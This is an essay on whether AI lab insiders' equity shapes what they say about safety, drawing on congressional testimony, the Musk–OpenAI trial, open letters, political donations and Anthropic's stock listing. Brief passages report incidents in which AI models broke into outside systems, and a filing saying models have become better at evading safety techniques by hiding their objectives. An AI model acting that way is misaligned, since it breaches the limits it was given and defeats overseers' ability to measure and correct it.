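Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened by saying that the executives who had testified earlier "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". He thought the former insiders had less reason to paint a rosy picture, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), but he gave no figures for either group. Altman, the best known of the executives, had told the subcommittee that he had no equity. Saunders, one of the former insiders, had worked at OpenAI for three years, long enough for three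 quarters of an ordinary four-year grant to vest. If he still held units, he was testifying against his own financial interest, and Hawley could have made a much stronger point by asking whether he did.

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders told senators that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and that weak internal security would have let him and hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. He did not mention his own equity, and the subject comes up only in an appendix, where he reproduced the "right to warn" letter with its clause on vested benefits.

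Toner didn't mention equity either in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), though she gave her dates on OpenAI's board and made clear that she spoke only for herself. Mentioning it would have helped her, because OpenAI had publicly said that its independent directors held no equity, and she had been one of them.

She did write that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked what she had in mind. She described how Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. She also cited concerns inside OpenAI that the company had not fully carried out its safety commitments before launching GPT-4o, a day ahead of a Google event. Both are examples of companies hurrying to beat competitors and good reasons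 to worry about commercial pressure, but neither is evidence of whether owning shares changes what an individual employee believes about risk.

When Blumenthal asked about whistleblowers, Saunders told him about OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to departing employees' equity. Saunders had resigned in February 2024, so his 60 days to sign ran out before Vox revealed the terms in May. He didn't say whether he had signed or what equity he held, and Blumenthal turned to the next witness.

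Blumenthal also asked whether promotions, pay and bonuses rewarded safety work. Harris recalled an acquaintance who avoided teams like his at Facebook because they could never show impact in a performance review. Mitchell said people who focus on safety are promoted more slowly, so they are less likely to become leaders. Companies often base new stock grants on performance reviews, so safety staff could end up with less equity than their colleagues. They would then have less to lose by speaking out, but also less influence while they stay.

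The House requires outside witnesses to disclose relevant government grants, foreign government payments and certain positions in interested organisations, but not the shares they own. The Senate has no comparable form that applies to all its committees.

### Later hearings

In 2023, Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. On May 8, 2025, he testified before its Commerce Committee alongside executives from Microsoft, the chip company AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. The four urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Altman warned against letting ill-considered regulations slow American AI.

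Altman had no direct stake on either occasion, so owning OpenAI shares can't explain why he changed his emphasis. OpenAI had become a much bigger business, Washington had a new administration that disliked regulation, and Chinese competitors had improved. Any of these could influence a chief executive who owns no shares in the company. Senators could look up the other three witnesses' shareholdings in public filings, but they had to rely on Altman's own statement about his.

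Toner testified again on April 22, 2026, at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on Chinese theft of American technology, according to CSET (2026), the Georgetown University centre she then led on an interim basis. Among other subjects, she discussed distillation attacks, in which Chinese companies train their models on the answers of stronger American ones. Preventing these attacks would help OpenAI and its American competitors. A shareholder has more to gain from testimony like this than from criticism of the company, though listeners tend to ask about a former insider's shares when they hear criticism. Toner's lack of equity is at least as relevant to her recommendations in 2026 as to her warnings in 2024.

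### The former employees' brief in Musk's lawsuit

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Steven Adler, asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit through an amicus brief, which gives a court the views of outsiders to a case. They explained their interest in the case by saying they had joined OpenAI partly because it promised that its nonprofit would stay in control, and they objected to a restructuring that could end that control.

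Todor Markov made the most useful disclosure when he told a reporter about his savings in OpenAI equity. It made his support for the lawsuit more credible, despite his new job at Anthropic, a rival.

Nobody cross-examines people who file amicus briefs. Federal appeals courts require them to state whether a party to the case wrote or paid for the brief, but not whether they own shares in a party. The twelve could have added a short paragraph stating each person's current employer and whether they still held OpenAI units. Some may understandably have wanted to keep their finances private, but disclosing OpenAI equity would have strengthened their argument, and OpenAI's lawyers could easily have discovered a job at a rival anyway.

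### Greg Brockman on the witness stand

Brockman testified on May 4, 2026, in the trial's second week. He told Molo that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $20 billion and perhaps as much as $30 billion, according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. He agreed that it was close to $30 billion, a figure not previously known, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026). He had invested none of his own money, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). He had received a significant stake when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, and had never made the $100,000 donation he promised when the founders set up the nonprofit.

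Brockman's $30 billion stake is about 3.5% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. He testified that staff held about 25% of the company, so he owned about a seventh of their equity. If he kept it all, his stake would be worth about $44 billion at November's $1.25 trillion valuation, before allowing for new shares. Forbes put his fortune at $25.5 billion in September, according to *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI* (Park, 2026), so estimates of an unlisted stake can differ by billions even when its existence is public.

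For years Brockman had spoken for OpenAI, and helped fund political groups that promote AI, without the public knowing how much he stood to gain. (*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he backed out of a second $25 million gift to one of these groups in October 2026.) A filing for a stock market listing would eventually have revealed his stake, but *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work that safety still required.

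Molo used the stake to argue that Brockman had wanted money all along. He read from Brockman's private 2017 journal, in which Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He asked why Brockman had not given $29 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit and kept the $1 billion he had written about. Brockman answered that he and others had put "blood, sweat, and tears" into the company after Musk left. Musk's side presented the stake as proof that OpenAI had sacrificed its mission, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026).

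Brockman's journal is better evidence of his motives than his $30 billion stake is. He wrote it for himself, nine years before the trial and before OpenAI had a for-profit arm. The size of the stake mostly reflects how well OpenAI did after 2019, which nobody could have known then. The journal shows only that he wanted to be very rich, which is compatible with believing in the mission. Brockman testified that his financial interests came second to the mission.

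Molo also argued that Brockman was too close to Altman to be an independent witness. In 2017 Altman had given Brockman a share, then worth $10 million, in the family office that manages Altman's investments. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, learned of it from Altman and warned Musk by email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam". When Molo pressed him about his loyalty to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

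Brockman also held shares in Helion, CoreWeave and Cerebras, a chip company, all of which have signed major deals with OpenAI. He owned the Cerebras shares at times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the company. Because of these holdings, his financial interests may not always match OpenAI's. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier, Brockman would lose a little on his OpenAI stake but might gain more from the supplier's shares, depending on how much of each he owned.

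Brockman's OpenAI stake also gave him a large interest in the verdict. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages and the removal of both Brockman and Altman from their posts. If OpenAI had paid the whole sum and lost an equal amount of value, its shares would have fallen by nearly 18%, and Brockman would have lost about $5 billion. Altman would have lost very little on his OpenAI holding. This difference also matters when weighing Altman's promise, made in the Vanity Fair interview, to put OpenAI's mission first after a listing even if the stock "falls a lot", because the losses would fall on Brockman, the staff and investors.

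### Musk and the other witnesses

Musk, whose lawyer was questioning Brockman's motives, had financial interests of his own. He owned a competitor, xAI, through SpaceX, and was preparing to list SpaceX that summer, which could make him the world's first trillionaire, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI argued that he was suing to damage a rival. Altman also testified that in 2017 Musk had wanted a majority of the equity in the for-profit company the founders were planning, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That would have been a far larger share of OpenAI than the one Musk was attacking Brockman for owning.

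According to Molo's summary, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman disagreed. Sutskever and Murati have each founded an AI company since leaving OpenAI, so they could benefit from damage to Altman's reputation. Toner and McCauley had no such business and, according to OpenAI, no equity. Because the witnesses had such different financial interests, money is unlikely to explain all four of their similar accounts. But Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had all voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and had an obvious reason to defend that decision, which a list of shareholdings would not reveal.

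### What a fact-finder can do with the answer

The speakers faced very different amounts of questioning.

| Setting | Who could question the speaker | What came out about equity |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, Senate, May 2023 | Senators, in short rounds | "No equity", without the indirect interest |
| Saunders and Toner, Senate, September 2024 | Senators, in five-minute rounds | Nothing in either written statement about their own holdings |
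| Twelve former employees, April 2025 | Nobody | Markov's savings, which he described to a reporter |
| Brockman, trial, May 2026 | An opposing lawyer with his journal and emails | Nearly $30 billion, the family office and shares in OpenAI's partners |
| Altman, trial, May 2026 | The same lawyer | The indirect interest and a third of Helion |

Altman was under oath in both 2023 and 2026. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true but misleading answer is not perjury. Samuel Bronston had been asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and had replied that his company had once had one. The court held that lawyers must notice an evasive answer and ask again. A senator with five minutes for questions will usually not do that, especially after an answer as disarming as "I have no equity."

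Molo had days to question witnesses, documents from 2017 that they could not revise, and a client who would benefit from an embarrassing answer. People who disclose voluntarily choose how much to reveal, and Brockman would have had no reason to volunteer his journal. But an opposing lawyer asks only what helps his client. Molo had no reason to ask questions that made Brockman's stake look innocent, or to dwell on Musk's plans for SpaceX, so it was up to OpenAI's lawyers to raise those subjects.

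Jurors have to decide how much weight to give a witness with $30 billion at stake. Under the model instructions for federal juries in California, they may consider a witness's interest in the outcome and may believe all, part or none of the testimony. The instructions contain no formula for weighing that interest.

A sensible juror would discount some of Brockman's testimony more than the rest. He testified that donors had given OpenAI's nonprofit less than $150 million, a figure that accounts could confirm regardless of what he owned. His claim that money still comes second to the mission deserves a large discount because only he can vouch for it. His account of the family office falls in between. He said that he and Altman had told Musk about it in 2017 when Musk asked, and Birchall's email, though written to cast doubt on his loyalty, confirms that Musk knew that year.

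Altman and Brockman also gave the same main defence, that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm to pay for its computers. Altman had almost no stake in OpenAI and Brockman had $30 billion, so equity can't be the only reason someone would say this. It may be true, or both may have said it because they were defendants with their jobs at risk.

Jurors sometimes have less information than the public. Two days before the trial began, Musk texted Brockman about a settlement and warned him that he and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge kept the message from the jury, though newspapers printed it. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit later in May, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The verdict alone doesn't show whether jurors believed Brockman despite his stake, or how much the stake mattered to them.

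Most people who comment on AI safety will never face a trial, so Congress could reach more of them by asking better questions. Committees could ask every witness in writing whether they hold a direct or indirect financial interest in any company the hearing concerns, and roughly how large it is. Altman would have had to disclose his indirect interest through Y Combinator, Toner could have written "none", and Saunders could have told the senators whether his testimony was costing him money.

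## Employees' open letters and executives' political spending

People who never testify can still influence AI policy by signing open letters and giving money to political groups. In 2026, OpenAI staff signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI development and donated to a congressional candidate who wanted to regulate it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had given $25 million to a group that campaigned against that candidate. Most OpenAI staff own equity in the company, so owning equity can't by itself explain which side they took.

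### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published a short statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They said competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development.

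The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praised this because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the risks are. Nate Soares of MIRI, an institute that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the statement was too soft. He objected that it opens with AI's benefits when experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is between 2% and 20% or more than 90%.

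The copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The count had reached 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Other signatories include Joe Carlsmith, Evan Hubinger, Jasmine Wang and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later.

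The list gives each signatory's name (or "Anonymous"), employer and sometimes job title. It has no field for equity, and none of the signatories' comments that thezvi reprinted mentions shares. Readers could guess that most signatories held some, but not how much. The statement could have disclosed stock ownership for the whole group in one sentence, such as "nearly all of us own stock in the companies we work for".

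OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore much safer than it had been for the 13 people behind the "right to warn" letter of 2024. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names.

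In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework.

### What a shareholder loses if every lab slows down

Shareholders who ask for their own industry to slow down appear to be arguing against their financial interest. Their loss would depend on who else slows down. The table uses invented percentages for an employee who holds $2 million of stock in one lab.

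| What happens | Change in the lab's value | Change in the employee's stake |
|---|---|---|
| The lab stops developing new models for a year and its rivals carry on | −40% | −$800,000 |
| Every lab slows down, and growth in sales arrives later | −10% | −$200,000 |
| Every lab slows down, saves money on training and keeps selling its current models | +5% | +$100,000 |

A lab that stops alone loses customers to rivals with newer models. If all the labs slow down together, they avoid this, and newcomers may find it harder to catch up. Investors who value a company at more than $1 trillion are counting on fast growth, so a slowdown lasting several years would probably lower share prices. A slowdown of a few months might barely affect them or even raise them. Staff at Google and Meta would gain or lose less, because most of those companies' revenue comes from advertising.

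The signatories asked only for the tools, so the expected loss is the possible loss multiplied by how much the letter raises the chance of a slowdown. If the letter raised that chance by five percentage points, the expected loss in the middle row would be $10,000. Divided equally among the 1,324 signatures, that would be less than $8 each.

On the same assumptions, a successful campaign to stop only the employee's own lab would have an expected cost of $40,000, though one person's signature would still account for very little of that. The employer's reaction is probably the bigger difference, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a call to prepare for a collective slowdown and would hardly have endorsed a call for themselves to stop. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore weak evidence that someone will put safety ahead of their own interests, and weaker than publicly asking their own company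 to stop would be.

The signatories were not necessarily acting out of self-interest. Someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe would also want a collective slowdown, because a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, argued that people must coordinate to survive because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Sincere and selfish employees could sign the same statement, so judging their motives requires looking at what else they do.

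The share of staff who signed is only slightly more informative. An estimate quoted by thezvi put it at 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab DeepMind, using headcounts from LinkedIn that may be too high. Google's staff signed at the lowest rate even though a slowdown threatens their shares least, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of losing money had kept many people from signing. But Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and its chief executive signed, so the comparison can't show that money had no effect.

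Some people at the labs later went further than the letter. Nolan reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he favoured voluntary slowdowns by the labs as well as binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training while they investigated incidents in which their models had broken into outside systems. These pauses are better evidence than the endorsements, since a company that pauses voluntarily can lose ground to rivals. But they were limited, and on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

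### Greg Brockman and Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 and hoped to copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent $10 million against one Senate candidate in California, according to Fortune (2025). It backs candidates from both parties who favour the AI industry and campaigns against those who want stricter regulation or limits on new data centers.

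Brockman and his wife, Anna, promised the group $50 million, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. They gave half of it. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI, gave $25 million each.

Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, analysed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They found that the Brockmans had given $50 million to two networks, Leading the Future and the pro-Trump MAGA Inc. About $25 million of that went to MAGA Inc.

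Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had championed a law requiring AI labs to meet safety and reporting standards. In his primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, the group spent $8 million against him and safety-minded groups spent $19 million for him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, whom neither side had backed. Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

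At a tense meeting in May, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, to explain its relationship with Leading the Future, the super PAC Brockman had donated to. On June 1 the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which stated that OpenAI had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded political committee. It added that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations".

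Some staff welcomed the statement, but it left out that Lehane had advised on setting up the group, as Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* pointed out. The article also quoted a text message in which Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated nonprofit, described OpenAI as one of four entities funding his project. Leading the Future replied that it and its affiliates had never received money from OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Lehane was no longer involved. Leamer may have mistaken money from Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, for the company's.

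Around the end of September, Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", Stan reported. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credited the reversal to pressure from employees, drawing on internal Slack messages. Brockman's explanation is compatible with that. The decision did not cripple the super PAC, which in July was holding $31 million for the midterm elections, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

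Brockman's stake in OpenAI was close to $30 billion, so a rise of less than 0.1% in the company's value would have repaid the first $25 million he donated. Blocking a costly law could plausibly achieve that. The donation therefore made financial sense, but he may also believe that strict rules would be bad for the country, and this calculation can't show whether he does.

The employees who objected presumably also had a financial interest in OpenAI's success. If Leading the Future's policies would have raised the share price, the employees were arguing against that interest. But an unpopular campaign can also hurt a company. Bruce Freed, whose nonprofit promotes the disclosure of corporate political spending, told Inc. (2026) that contributions by top executives "can pose a serious risk to a company". Staff who wanted the donations to stop could have been protecting their equity as well as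 acting on principle.

### Anthropic and its staff

Anthropic gave $20 million of company funds in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and another $20 million in July. The two donations total more than the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its July announcement that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate.

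That restriction is less strict than it sounds, because Public First Action can spend Anthropic's money on public education and other donors' money on campaigns. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that came from Anthropic. In one quarter, it gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC that supported Bores.

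When it announced the first donation, Anthropic (2026) said the policies it supported were not for its own benefit, because they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. This is a fair description of some of them. In July it asked that governments be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, which could cost Anthropic a great deal. But it also supports export controls on AI chips and measures against distillation attacks, which would mainly hurt foreign rivals and could raise Anthropic's value. At a valuation of $1.2 trillion, a rise of 0.004% would more than repay the whole $40 million.

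Anthropic's employees gave money of their own, as did some staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million |
| Dario Amodei | Public First, a super PAC for AI safeguards | $1 million |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First | $2.2 million |
| Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic researcher | Dream NYC, a pro-Bores committee | $790,000 |
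| OpenAI employees | Two pro-Bores committees | $405,000 |
| 45 Anthropic employees | Bores's campaign | $254,000 |
| 16 OpenAI employees | Bores's campaign | $86,000 |
| A Google DeepMind engineer | Public First | $250,000 |

The donors were a small minority of each company's staff, and many of the largest donors appeared to work on AI safety, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Their views are therefore a poor guide to those of a typical shareholder at either company.

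Their donations are still better evidence of sincerity than signatures on a letter, because the money is gone whether or not the policy succeeds. Someone with $10 million of Anthropic stock who gives $500,000 would need that donation alone to raise the company's value by 5% to break even. That is very unlikely, so an employee's donation makes little sense as an investment, while an executive's or a company's might. Amodei's $1 million donation is more like Brockman's than like those of Amodei's employees, because his stake is so much larger than theirs.

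### What campaign filings reveal

All the individual donations in the table are public because federal law requires political committees to report them. According to FEC guidance, a committee must record a donor's occupation and employer once that person's contributions to it exceed $200 in a calendar year. eCFR's *Identification* defines a donor's identification as name, address, occupation and employer, but not shareholdings.

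Brockman's filing gave his occupation as "President and co-founder" but did not show that he owned billions of dollars' worth of OpenAI, which became public only in court in May 2026.

The employer named in a filing can also mislead. Todor Markov signed the former employees' brief in Musk's lawsuit. The news site Transformer keeps a tracker of these filings, and one version listed him as an OpenAI donor to Bores and to Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate in San Francisco. Markov had moved to Anthropic by April 2025, and a separate page of the tracker lists other donations by him under Anthropic. Transformer warns on that page that filers occasionally give the wrong employer. Neither entry shows that he had much of his savings in OpenAI equity, as he had told a reporter.

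Donations to nonprofits can be even harder to trace. Leamer's group, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic voluntarily announced its donations to Public First Action, but the public has no full list of who gave the other $60 million.

Congress could require large donors to political groups to report their stakes in companies that the groups' policies would affect. The rule would be hard to confine to AI, because most large donors own something whose value legislation could change. Reporters could provide much of this disclosure now by asking any lab employee who gives more than, say, $100,000 whether they hold equity in an AI company and roughly how much, and publishing the answer or the refusal.

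## Anthropic's stock market listing and its employees' pledges to donate

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Before that, its staff could usually sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale. Their shares now have a daily market price, and they will soon be free to sell most of them. The listing also brought them under securities laws that affect what a company and its insiders can safely say in public. The seven co-founders and an unknown number of employees have promised much of their equity to charity, which might seem to remove their conflict of interest when they talk about safety.

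### The price and the lock-up

Anthropic announced on November 10 that it expected to charge $70 to $78 a share (Anthropic, 2026). It charged $83 and received about $91.6 billion from the public offering (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the 1.127 billion shares on offer, or 2%.

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). The price fell on most of the following days, in a weak market. American share indexes hit seven-month lows on the day of the listing (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). On November 24 the shares closed below the offer price (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026).

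| Moment | Share price | Value of 100,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $8.30 million |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $11.15 million |
| Close, November 19 | $97.17 | $9.72 million |
| Close, November 20 | $88.30 | $8.83 million |
| Lowest point, November 24 | $75.61 | $7.56 million |
| Close, November 24 | $81.91 | $8.19 million |

At $81.91 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion. Someone with 100,000 shares had lost about $1.5 million on paper in three trading days. If a researcher's warning had lowered the price by 1% in that time, nobody could have distinguished that effect from everything else moving the shares.

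The daily price may matter more for its effect on shareholders' attention. The Anthropic employee who doubted that his equity had ever crossed his mind during an internal argument wrote that in 2025. At the time, the equity's value changed only a few times a year, after a funding round or a tender offer. It is probably harder to forget now that anyone can check the price during a meeting.

Most of the staff's equity is still under a lock-up. On the first day, non-founder directors and officers, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that this limit was 10% of the whole group's locked-up shares. If the 10% limit also applied to each person, an employee with the average stake of $43.9 million could have sold about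 $4.4 million.

More shares become available to sell on December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2, but those batches also include investors' shares. Another 1.7 billion become available just after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. Many employees cannot sell or even give away most of their shares until next spring, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story.

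Until the spring is over, listeners have no good reason to infer anything from an Anthropic employee still owning most of their stock. After that, it will be fair to ask why they haven't sold, as it already is with Google employees. Early sales also matter, because a researcher who has already made $4.4 million from them can afford to lose an argument or their job.

Once the lock-up ends, Anthropic will not control who sells its shares on Nasdaq as it can in a private share sale, a power that OpenAI used as a threat in 2024. Anthropic could in principle have left a critic out of its February sale, which *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) described as open to former employees too.

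### Speaking while the company sells shares

American law bars a company from offering shares to the public before it files a registration statement, and restricts how it offers them until the SEC declares that statement effective. Buyers can demand their money back from a company that breaks these rules. Lawyers read "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in the company, so companies tend to say little in public in the months before a listing. After Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 listing, Google added the whole interview to its prospectus.

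Anthropic showed such caution on June 1, 2026, when it announced in two short paragraphs that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement. It relied on Rule 135, which lets a company mention a planned offering without the mention counting as an offer. Another rule, 163A, protects remarks made more than 30 days before the filing if they don't refer to the offering. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* argued that Anthropic had lost this protection by late summer because it was expected to file soon after September 7, but the company filed on October 26. Companies seldom know exactly when the 30 days will start, so careful lawyers begin restricting remarks early.

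These rules should restrict reassuring statements more than alarming ones. An employee who posts that Anthropic's models are the safest in the world is promoting the company, while a post that AI might kill everyone is unlikely to help sell shares, unless readers see such warnings as advertising. The rules also apply only to the company and people acting for it, so they may not cover a researcher's personal posts. But a legal department has little to gain from drawing these distinctions for 5,300 people, and asking them all to stay silent would be easier.

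Anthropic does not seem to have published guidance on what its staff could say, but their statements suggest that it didn't stop them from speaking, at least before the public filing. In June, within days of the confidential submission, Gizmodo reported on Anthropic authors who favoured having the option of slowing AI development down. Hundreds of employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* remarked that the prospectus was thought to be three weeks away when Evan Hubinger posted his agreement with Jacob Coxon in September.

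The weeks between October 26 and the listing are harder to judge because outsiders cannot know how many posts current staff decided not to write. Coxon protested on the day of the listing, but he had already left the company.

### Misleading investors and insider trading

Once investors own the shares, they can sue if the registration statement misstates something important or omits a fact needed to keep it from misleading people. They can also sue over other public statements if the company knew these were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it reached that opinion. A rating of "very low" risk is an opinion of this kind. A system card isn't part of the registration statement, but a safety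 team that writes one at a listed company still has a legal reason to describe weak tests as weak.

The same liability gives the company a reason to dislike frankness from its employees. If a Claude model caused a disaster and the shares collapsed, the shareholders' lawyers would quote Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Anthropic could respond by asking staff to stop writing such things, or by disclosing the worry in its own filings, as it has done, which offers some protection.

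The listing gives staff some legal protection in return. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which does not cover most private companies, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. An Anthropic researcher who believed that the company was hiding a dangerous test result from investors could now use that law, but it doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper.

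Insider trading law restricts when staff may sell shares more than it restricts what they may say. An employee who learns something important that the public doesn't know, such as a failed safety test that will delay the next model, must not trade on it or, in return for a personal benefit, pass it to someone who will. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a former insurance executive told an analyst about a huge fraud at his old company, and the analyst's clients sold their shares. The Supreme Court ruled that the analyst had not broken the law, because the executive had wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing from the tip. A safety researcher who publishes a warning and doesn't trade would be in a similar position to the executive, although they could still be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

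A researcher who sold $2 million of stock three days before publishing an alarming essay would be in serious trouble, and the essay would lose credibility. One remedy is a 10b5-1 plan, in which a shareholder sets the amounts, dates or prices of future sales while holding no inside information. In July 2026 Anthropic was considering requiring ordinary employees to sell through such plans, according to *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026), which relayed a report by The Information. Only 13% of the hundred largest listed American companies require or encourage even their directors and top executives to trade exclusively through such plans.

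Anthropic reportedly considered compulsory plans for selling shares so that it could keep its staff well informed. Amodei gives long talks to employees twice a month, and sharing that much information makes them all insiders. The plans would also protect critics from accusations of timing a sale around a warning. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic adopted the plans.

### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

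In its S-1, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that this concern exists "within our organization". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights some less familiar problems from the filing's roughly 94 pages of risks. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure their alignment. The entire insurance industry might also be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

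These warnings are weak evidence of candour, though they are striking in a document that sells shares. Companies list every risk they can think of because investors can't easily sue over a risk that was disclosed. The warnings also don't include an estimate of how likely the danger is, whereas Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought the filing understated the problem. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he objected that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. He also thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his reading, Anthropic's main plan is to have AI improve AI, it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this, and it would slow down only if the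 whole industry did.

The complaint about costs seems to me the more important of the two, because it affects what the company can do later.

A board that has told investors plainly that it may give up revenue for safety is in a strong position when it does so, whereas reassuring them leads to angrier shareholders, and perhaps lawsuits, when the board most needs to act. Anthropic's legal form helps because a public benefit corporation must weigh its stated purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

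Anthropic has been blunter with job applicants. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported in August that interviewers were asking candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question suggests that Anthropic's leaders think equity could sway their staff. But it is a poor test, since most candidates can guess the answer the interviewer hopes for.

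Anthropic also told investors that its safety positions could hurt the business. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the company warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as well as selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. In February President Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose.

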